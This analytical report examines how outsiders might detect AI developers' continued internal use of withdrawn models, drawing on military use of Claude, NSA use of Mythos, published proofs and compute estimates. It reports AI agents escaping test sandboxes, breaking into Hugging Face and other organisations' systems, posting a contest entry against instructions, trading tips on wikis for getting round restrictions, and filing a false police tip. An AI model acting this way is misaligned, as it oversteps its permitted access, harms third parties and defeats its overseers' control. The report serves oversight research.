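OpenAI also argues that limited internal use is a safety measure. No fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do over hours or days of real work, so a developer learns more by giving the model to a few monitored users and stopping when something goes wrong. The July case supports this. Staff use exposed failures that the tests had missed, OpenAI turned them into new tests, and in the replays the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, but it gave no figures and replayed only a small set of cases.

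The company added that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since it restored access. The reliability of that claim depends on how closely OpenAI was monitoring the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every research job in which models used tools, and according to Forlini, it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only a week after it happened. But the monitoring had concentrated on staff use of advanced models, so OpenAI was better able to notice trouble with the restored model than with an ordinary test run.

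Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing its failures so candidly, but objected to the model's return. He thought the new safeguards mostly caught its attempts to evade its limits and did not remove its inclination to make them. Other commentators were divided over the August slowdown. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and argued that laboratories should take whatever time they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

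By the time Astra was on sale, OpenAI had changed its procedure for internal use. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it from internal use. The evaluation should catch failures like the ones already seen, but by OpenAI's own argument it will miss some new ones, so OpenAI will probably have to pause another internal model at some point. Outsiders cannot tell how often this already happens, at OpenAI or elsewhere, because a developer that pauses an internal model without announcing it looks the same to them as one that has never needed to.

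## US military and intelligence use of Claude under an official ban

In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Unlike in a public halt, Anthropic kept selling Claude to everyone else, so the public service provided no evidence of what the agencies were doing. OpenAI could search its own systems for leftover copies of the model it had shut down, but much of the military's use of Claude was on networks that Anthropic could not monitor.

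### What the ban allowed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the ban. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The dispute began when the department demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

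At 3:47pm on Friday 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. In the same post, he gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage national security systems. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

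Most civilian agencies that used Claude cut it off within days. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the government's personnel office removed or blocked it, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. Their internal messages are in the court record, so outsiders have unusually good evidence of what these agencies told their staff.

The military's deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes two leaked memos from the department's chief information officer, each allowing 180 days. The first, from early March, set a deadline of 2 September. The second, dated 2 April, was almost identical but restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. It also omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk.

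That change may have been a response to the courts. On 26 March, the California court had suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order and the designation, while leaving the department free to change suppliers in the ordinary way. On 27 August, it ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a week after the ruling Under Secretary Emil Michael insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court sided with the department on 25 September.

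For most of 2026, then, someone who discovered that a military unit was using Claude had not discovered a breach of the ban.

### Claude in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after the order. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, had used Claude in the strikes. The Journal listed the uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

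The Washington Post then identified the software involved as the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, and its main industry partner is Palantir, a data analytics company. Three people familiar with Maven told the Post that it was drawing on classified data from satellites and other surveillance to help find and rank targets. The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried the story, reports that Claude was part of the system and that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

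The military's use of Claude hours after the ban was not defiance, since both Trump and Hegseth had explicitly given the department six months to stop using it. Much of the coverage made it sound like defiance by stressing the timing.

The newspaper reports that the military used Claude relied on anonymous sources, and readers cannot tell whether the Journal and the Post spoke to some of the same people. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, also concluded by 3 March that Central Command probably used Claude through Maven. But it inferred this from Claude's earlier use in Venezuela and Palantir's known links with the Pentagon, so its conclusion adds little to the newspapers' evidence.

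The best evidence came on 17 March from Cameron Stanley, who oversees AI at the Pentagon. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), he expected the military to need over a month before it could begin replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The words about Iran are the reporter's paraphrase, but Stanley had no obvious reason to exaggerate the military's dependence on a supplier it had just banned. His remarks come close to official confirmation that US forces used Anthropic's products in the war, though not that they used them to choose targets.

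Three days later, Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith said the Marines would not use Claude in their version of Maven. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that he cited the department's new guidance. The services were evidently applying the same phase-out differently, so an outsider who learned that a unit was running Maven could not assume it was also running Claude.

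### What Anthropic could see

One of the strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

The court record makes that believable, though it may sound evasive. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. Anthropic had a motive to stress these limits, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage its models in the middle of a war. But the government did not dispute them in court, even though it had a motive to do so.

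Amodei would have said the same thing whether or not Claude had helped select the school as a target, so the likelihood ratio of his statement is about 1.

Anthropic had some knowledge of how the department used Claude. The day before the ban, it had publicly listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among those uses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also describes Michael's complaint that an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor that supports the military, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. So the company sometimes heard about particular operations, perhaps from its partners or the press.

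The table shows what each party could probably see. The court record supports the entries for Anthropic, and the others are inferences from each party's role.

| Party | Could probably see | Could probably not see |
|---|---|---|
| Military users | Their own prompts and Claude's answers | What other units did with Claude |
| The department and the contractors that run its platforms | Records of use, including risk scores | Some uses of Claude inside other companies' software |
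| Anthropic | Its contracts, the models it supplied, feedback from the department | Prompts, risk scores, most operations |
| Congressional intelligence committees | What agency heads told them | What agency heads left out |
| The public | Published orders, court filings, leaks | Almost everything else |

An outsider investigating Claude's role at Minab would need records from the second row and the military's file on the target, and even those might not be enough. Scientific American describes Claude as summarising information for the department, without the ability to "pull a trigger". Its contribution to a strike might be a summary that an analyst read days earlier, along with a dozen other documents. The logs could show that Claude wrote the summary, but investigators would still have to work out whether it affected the strike.

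There is good evidence that Maven included Claude and that the military used Claude during the campaign. Whether Claude contributed to a particular strike is a separate question, and there is almost no public evidence on whether it did so at Minab.

### The National Security Agency and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Defense Department. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the powerful hacking model Anthropic had announced twelve days earlier. Axios had two sources, one of whom said use was also spreading elsewhere in the department. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

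The August court ruling also mentions the NSA's use, but the judge cited news reports for this, so the ruling adds little to them. It is better evidence for the more general claim that Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, which comes from a sworn statement by the company.

It is unclear whether the NSA was breaking the rules, and nobody has shown that it was. The phase-out applied to agencies already using Anthropic's products, and taking on a new model is hard to reconcile with phasing out its supplier. But by April the California court had suspended the February orders, and the designation still in force restricted what the department could buy, which may not have covered every kind of access. MeriTalk reports that Michael told a conference Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor, but treated Mythos as a separate matter, calling it a "national security moment". In early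 June, a presidential memorandum created a formal waiver process for contracts with AI companies that the government considered uncooperative. Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) cites analysts who thought the department had already made an exemption for Mythos. Senior officials at least tolerated the NSA's use.

Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos in June, when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* describes how this became public. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist repeated the remark, and alarmed speculation followed online. A US official then told the magazine's defence editor that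 Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had been running an authorised exercise. The official added that the red teams no longer had access to Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

While playing down one story, the official confirmed that the NSA had used the model and revealed that some of its staff had lost access to it. The New York Times then reported more details, and two anonymous sources spoke to Defense One's reporters.

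One of those two sources said that some analysts had learned on a Friday, apparently 19 June, that they would lose access to Mythos. Anthropic had announced a week earlier that it was disabling Mythos 5 for every customer. Part of the NSA may have kept a working copy for that week, or the notices may have gone out late. The analysts may also have been losing an older version, since people often called every version "Mythos". Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so unless the NSA had it early, much of the use that people were arguing about was probably of Mythos Preview.

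Nobody has publicly identified a part of the NSA that kept Mythos 5. The second source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. Breaking Defense had likewise reported, from interviews and published accounts, that the shutdown was not thought to affect the NSA's preview version. The agency therefore probably lost the newest model and kept an older one, though this is unconfirmed.

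The return of Mythos 5 was just as hard to track. According to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*, the Commerce Department did not say how many organisations it had approved on 26 June or what criteria it had used. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the model's users were expected to regain access. Neither article establishes that the NSA regained access.

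The NSA's loss of Mythos 5 shows that whether an agency can keep using a model depends on how it gets access. Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude Gov that is already running on a classified network, but an agency that gets access through a programme Anthropic runs can lose it as other customers do. A government that wants to keep using a model during a public halt therefore has a reason to obtain its own copy beforehand.

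### Secrecy and leaks

Governments can hide internal use in ways that companies cannot. An NSA analyst who reveals classified work can go to prison, whereas an engineer who talks about a company's unreleased model risks being fired or sued. Agencies can also withhold classified records from people who request them. Laws that require developers to report on their models may exempt defence, as the EU's does. A government can also change what counts as compliance, for instance by granting an unpublished waiver.

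Official statements are also weak evidence that use has stopped. On 13 June, Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever" three months earlier. But the department's phase-out still had more than three months to run, and the NSA had been using Mythos that spring.

Despite the secrecy, the main facts came out quickly. Reports of Claude's use in Iran appeared within days, and the report about the NSA came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One likely reason is that officials disagreed about the ban, so people on both sides had reasons to call a reporter. Axios described some who thought the military could not trust Anthropic and others who wanted the fight to end so that they could use its tools. The lawsuit also brought out documents that the government would not normally have published.

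This affects how much an outsider can conclude from silence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that continued use during a bitter public quarrel has an 80% chance of leaking within a year, and that a false leak is very unlikely. A year without leaks would then raise the probability of a full halt from 50% to about 83%. If officials all agree and the chance of a leak is only 10%, the same silence would raise it to only about 53%. This difference illustrates why the quick leaks of 2026 are a poor guide to a secret programme that nobody inside the government opposes.

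### How the department stopped

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers' models. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and Prensa Libre carried the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The claim is more plausible because the last leaked deadline expired at about that time.

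The department itself would find it difficult to be sure. In July, for example, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products, report any they found through an online form by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense points out that software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not realise that a program it uses sends requests to Claude. If 500 contractors each had an independent 1% chance of missing something (again, invented figures), an average of five would miss something, and the chance that none did would be under 1%.

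A few forgotten uses of this kind would not mean the department had lied, and they would matter much less than a targeting system that still relied on Claude. But the department might never find them, and it would have no reason to announce them if it did. Anthropic could not find them by looking at the military's prompts, and a reporter would need a source who had noticed one.

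## Proofs and accidents that revealed unreleased models at work

The military's use of Claude became public mostly because people talked about it. Outsiders learned of internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic from the models' work and actions. Sometimes the company published a model's work, and sometimes a model did something on another organisation's computers that its developer had not intended. None of the known examples involves a model withdrawn from the public in a halt, but staff use of such a model could leave the same kinds of traces. These cases therefore suggest how soon outsiders might find such traces and how much they could learn from them.

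### Results that companies chose to publish

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model's proof shows that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, found that δ can be 0.014.

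*An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result. Other outsiders learned of it when OpenAI announced it. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, wrote a companion paper with a simplified proof and credited the theorem to "an internal model at OpenAI". They could check the proof themselves, but they probably had to take OpenAI's word for where it came from.

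OpenAI did not say when the model found the proof. It must have done so some time before 20 May, since the mathematicians needed time to check the argument and write their own version. The model may have been idle on 20 May, because OpenAI's pause could already have begun.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with Claude. He released a statement and millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

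Four days after the announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Outsiders already had reason to think such a version existed. In August, Anthropic had credited an unreleased research version with progress on a related problem. That version raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reported that OpenAI also used an unreleased model for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

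Each of these results is strong evidence that the company had a very capable model and that somebody ran it, but much weaker evidence of which model it was. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem. Fable 5 was on general sale at the time. The same mathematician at the same company therefore produced one famous result with a public model and another with an unreleased one, and readers of the mathematics would have had no obvious way to tell which model was used for each.

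An outsider could give the public model the same problem and see whether it succeeds. Repeated failure would suggest that the company had used something stronger. But success also depends on how much computing power the model uses, and an outsider may not be able to afford as much as the developer. The test also has to happen before the answer is online, where a model could look it up.

Dating the model's work is an even bigger problem for detecting internal use after a halt. Suppose a company withdraws a model on 1 March and publishes a striking proof on 1 April. The model might have found the proof in February, and staff might have spent March checking it by hand. Say the company had a 30% chance of publishing such a result after a full halt, from work already done, and a 40% chance if staff were still using the model (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio for a full halt would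 then be 0.75, and someone who began at even odds would put the probability of a full halt at 43%.

The proof would be better evidence if part of it could not have existed before March, such as a step that relies on a theorem another mathematician first published in mid-March. Even then, a person could have added that step without the model.

A lack of published results is hardly evidence that a company has fully stopped using a model. Most of what staff do with a model, such as writing code or planning experiments, never leads to a notable theorem. A company that wanted to hide its use of a model would also keep any theorem to itself, or credit it to a person or a public model.

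A lack of public information about a model is weak evidence that it is not in use. The internal model chiefly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was in use by 26 June at the latest, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Unless it was also the model that disproved Erdős' conjecture, the public seems to have known nothing about it until 21 July, when OpenAI had to explain the break-in.

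Mills reports that people at both companies have debated whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use only, so published results may still become more important as evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models found flaws in it, reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them solve the test. The tests involved the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers but ran with reduced safeguards in these tests.

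Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack and how the company analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The company recognised that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know whose they were. It suggested that they ran on either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model. The agents in fact belonged to an AI developer testing its own unreleased model, a possibility the company did not mention.

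OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored the files during its own investigation.

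OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and that Hugging Face had by then reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, but it would have found it much harder to work out that the model mainly responsible was one nobody outside OpenAI had used.

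On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project had also used credentials they found online to create a repository on Hugging Face's site and run a small program. Hugging Face's July disclosure does not mention this, and OpenAI described it later in its technical report. Hugging Face caught a serious break-in within days, but may therefore have missed this quieter intrusion for weeks.

### A contest entry on GitHub

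The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős' conjecture also left an accidental trace. During an internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it got around the restrictions on its internet access and submitted its method to the contest's public GitHub page as entry number 287.

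OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. According to OpenAI, six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the model's entry. One of these records came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus 4.7 found the OpenAI model's method and built on it.

This was about as visible as a trace of internal use could be. Specialists studied it closely enough to improve on it, and GitHub shows when each entry was submitted, although OpenAI's account gives no date. But there is no sign that the contestants knew an unreleased model had posted it against instructions, which OpenAI explained publicly on 20 July. They cared whether the method worked and had little reason to ask who or what had written it.

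### The agents on the German wiki

In May and June, AI agents posted thousands of messages on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone could edit. Willison gives a timeline based on a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Agents posted test links on another wiki on 11 May and moved to DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They swapped answers to their tasks and tips for getting round their restrictions.

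The moderator had noticed the agents within ten days, but outsiders didn't learn whose they were for another three months. The researchers found the messages in late August, while searching the web for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and published their report on 4 September. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks by then (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

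The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half of the agents had names like "OpenAIResearcher", although this is weak evidence because anyone can give an agent a name. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. OpenAI employees also later visited the site repeatedly. These visits are stronger evidence, since few people have a reason to keep reading old pages on an obscure wiki, but the employees might have been investigating someone else's agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged the incident by 10 September, which removes most of the doubt.

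OpenAI was very probably running the agents itself. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes their activity as likely internal testing. The researchers also told Seetharaman and Satter that the agents' questions were typical of those that AI companies use to train and test models. It is less clear from the wiki whether the agents used an unreleased model, because companies also test the models they sell.

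The agents stopped editing the wiki on 22 June, apart from a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut them down, though their job may simply have ended. OpenAI was still running other agents, which its technical report describes breaking into part of its own research systems from 26 June. The lack of edits to the wiki was therefore not evidence that OpenAI had stopped running agents altogether.

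Volunteers then began looking for more. According to Axios, members of an online group called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, one of them a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not connect most of the new sites to any company. One researcher told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

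### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic found its accidents by reviewing more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

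Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes these tests as pre-release evaluations, so the Mythos 5 test probably took place before the model's launch on 9 June. It therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic used the model during the halt that began three days later.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or accessing data that required a fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

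More details of one of these cases became public because the Philadelphia police confirmed it. On 18 July, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

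Haiku 4.5 was already available to the public, so even if a detective had read the tip and guessed that an AI had written it, any of Anthropic's customers could have been responsible. Anthropic's own statement is the only evidence that the use was internal.

### Could accidents reveal a secret user?

The table compares how long the published results and the accidents took to become public, and who connected each one to a company.

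| Trace | When the model acted | When an outsider first saw it | Who connected it to the company | When the public learned this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős' conjecture | Undated, before 20 May | Before 20 May, by invitation | OpenAI | 20 May |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Undated, before 20 November | 20 November at the latest | Alpöge, who works for Anthropic | 20 November |
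| GitHub contest entry | No date in OpenAI's account | Before OpenAI closed the entry | OpenAI | 20 July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Messages on wikis | 11 May to 2 July | 2 June, as spam | Independent researchers | 4 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 7 October | Anthropic | 9 October |

The wiki messages were the only trace that outsiders connected to a company before the company did so publicly. The table probably overstates how well outsiders do, since it cannot include accidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

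An accident reveals continued internal use only if the model gets access to the internet, it does something on somebody else's system, the system's owner notices, and someone traces the activity to the developer. Suppose the chances of these four steps in a given month are 50%, 20%, 30% and 25%, each assuming the previous steps have happened. These figures are invented, but none is especially low. Together they give a 0.75% chance that an accident exposes the developer that month. Even if the months were independent, a whole year without such an accident would raise the probability of a full halt from 50% to only about 52%.

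Whether the owner notices depends heavily on who the owner is. Hugging Face had a security team and software that could distinguish an intrusion from ordinary traffic. DseWiki had a moderator who deleted pages, and the police website had a spam label. A harmless action on a neglected site may never be noticed.

Organised searching could improve the odds. The wiki researchers went looking for agents instead of waiting for a victim to complain, and they and the volunteers found many more sites within days of their report. If such searches doubled both the chance of noticing an accident and the chance of tracing it, the monthly figure would rise from 0.75% to 3%.

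But developers are also making accidents less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI also blocked outgoing connections, at least at first, from the kind of research environment its models had escaped. These measures are sensible and protect people whose websites the models might have damaged, but they also remove the most common source of accidental traces. If the chance that a model can reach the internet fell from 50% to 5%, even the improved monthly figure would drop from 3% to 0.3%.

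Anthropic's change covers evaluations, so a model doing everyday work for staff could presumably still leave traces on the web. But a developer secretly using a withdrawn model would have a strong reason to keep it entirely offline. Accidents are therefore more likely to expose careless developers than those trying to hide.

When an accident does become known, it is easier to date than the work behind a published proof. Server logs usually show when it happened, so outsiders can tell whether it came before or after a halt. But the logs rarely show which model was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, had a detailed record of the agents' actions but did not know which model had carried them out.

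Suppose OpenAI had announced a full halt of its internal research model on 1 July, and the same break-in had followed ten days later. Hugging Face could have proved that agents had attacked it and could have traced them to OpenAI through the matching credentials. OpenAI could then have blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and had taken part. Hugging Face would have needed OpenAI's records to show that the halted model was also involved.

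## How much computing internal use needs

Accidents expose secret internal use only by luck. But running a model always requires chips, which cost money and use electricity, so an outside party might look for internal use in a developer's accounts or power consumption. A full halt should free more chips than a halt to public service alone, because it also frees the chips that staff were using.

### Where the computing goes

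Anthropic published the most detailed recent figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. American regulators require this document before a company sells shares to the public.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of the computing went to research and development (R&D) and less than a third to serving customers. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, puts spending in the third quarter at $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half.

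OpenAI's spending had a similar split in 2024. The research group Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments. Longterm Wiki summarises Epoch's figures as about $5 billion for R&D and $2 billion for inference.

The R&D share does not measure internal use, because R&D includes training new models and running experiments that never lead to a product. Epoch AI found that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, took only a minority of R&D computing at the three companies it compared. When an engineer uses Claude to write training code, that use presumably counts toward the same R&D total as the training itself. The total would not show which model the engineer used, so it could not be used to tell whether Anthropic's staff kept using Fable 5 in June.

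### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has published a more direct measure. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, valued at the list prices that customers pay. OpenAI's headcount is harder to pin down, so suppose it has 1,000 researchers who each use this amount every day of the year:

*$2,400 × 1,000 × 365 = about $0.88 billion a year*

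The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, so this comes to 1.8% of revenue.

The estimate is probably too low because it uses the median, $2,400 a day, rather than the mean. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. If this figure marks the 90th percentile, and spending follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided one in which a few people account for much of the total, then the mean is the median multiplied by *e*^(σ²/2). Here σ is ln(23,000 ÷ 2,400) ÷ 1.28, or about 1.76, so the mean is nearly five times the median, or about $11,400 a day.

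The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Use per year at list prices | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers use $2,400 every day | $0.88 billion | 1.8% |
| They use it only on 250 working days | $0.60 billion | 1.2% |
| There are 3,000 researchers | $2.6 billion | 5.3% |
| The mean is $11,400 | $4.2 billion | 8.3% |

All four rows leave out training and staff who aren't researchers. They may also leave out the cost of monitoring the agents, which Mink, in the newsletter The Rundown AI, puts at about 20% of the cost of the inference being monitored.

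List prices, however, make internal use look larger than it is. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid $16.3 billion, over five times the cost of the computing needed to serve them, which was less than $3 billion. If OpenAI's list prices are also about five and a half times its costs, the $0.88 billion shrinks to about $0.16 billion, and the $4.2 billion to about $0.76 billion. This estimate is rough, since the two companies price their models differently and many customers pay by subscription. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI researchers' use of AI would then account for roughly 0.3% to 1.5% of the company's computing.

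These percentages will soon be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that the median was only a little over $600 a day in mid-August, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page estimated in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That growth can't last long, because six more months of it would take the $0.88 billion to $56 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

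### Three uses for the freed chips

Suppose that for every 100 chips a developer has, 30 serve customers, 2 run agents for staff, and 68 train new models or run experiments. (The 30 is close to the upper limit of Anthropic's estimated share, and the 2 is slightly above the top of the range for OpenAI.) A public halt, which withdraws all the developer's models from customers, frees 30 chips. A full halt, which also ends internal use of those models, frees 32. Neither halt necessarily stops the training of new models.

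| What the freed chips do | Revenue | Cloud bill | Energy use | Possible under a full halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | Lost | Same until contracts end | Falls by up to a third | Yes |
| Train new models | Lost | Same | About the same | Yes |
| Run internal agents on the withdrawn models | Lost | Same | About the same | No |

Revenue disappears in every row, so its loss has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though that loss is the most visible financial effect of a halt.

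Energy use depends mainly on whether the developer finds other work for the chips. If the chips sit idle, consumption falls by nearly a third under either kind of halt, and the only difference is the energy used by the 2 chips that staff were using. If the chips go to training, consumption barely changes, though its daily pattern might become flatter, because customers send more requests in working hours while a training run continues through the night. But agents can also work through the night, so an outsider could not tell from a flatter pattern whether training or agents had replaced the customers.

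Running agents on all 30 chips would increase internal use sixteenfold, from 2 chips to 32. This might greatly speed up the developer's research, but its revenue and cloud bill would be the same as if the chips were idle.

A developer that still has money is unlikely to leave its chips idle for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. That gives the company a strong motive to use any spare chips for research. This doesn't establish whether it would use them for training or for running agents, and the two are hard to separate because agents now help prepare and monitor training runs.

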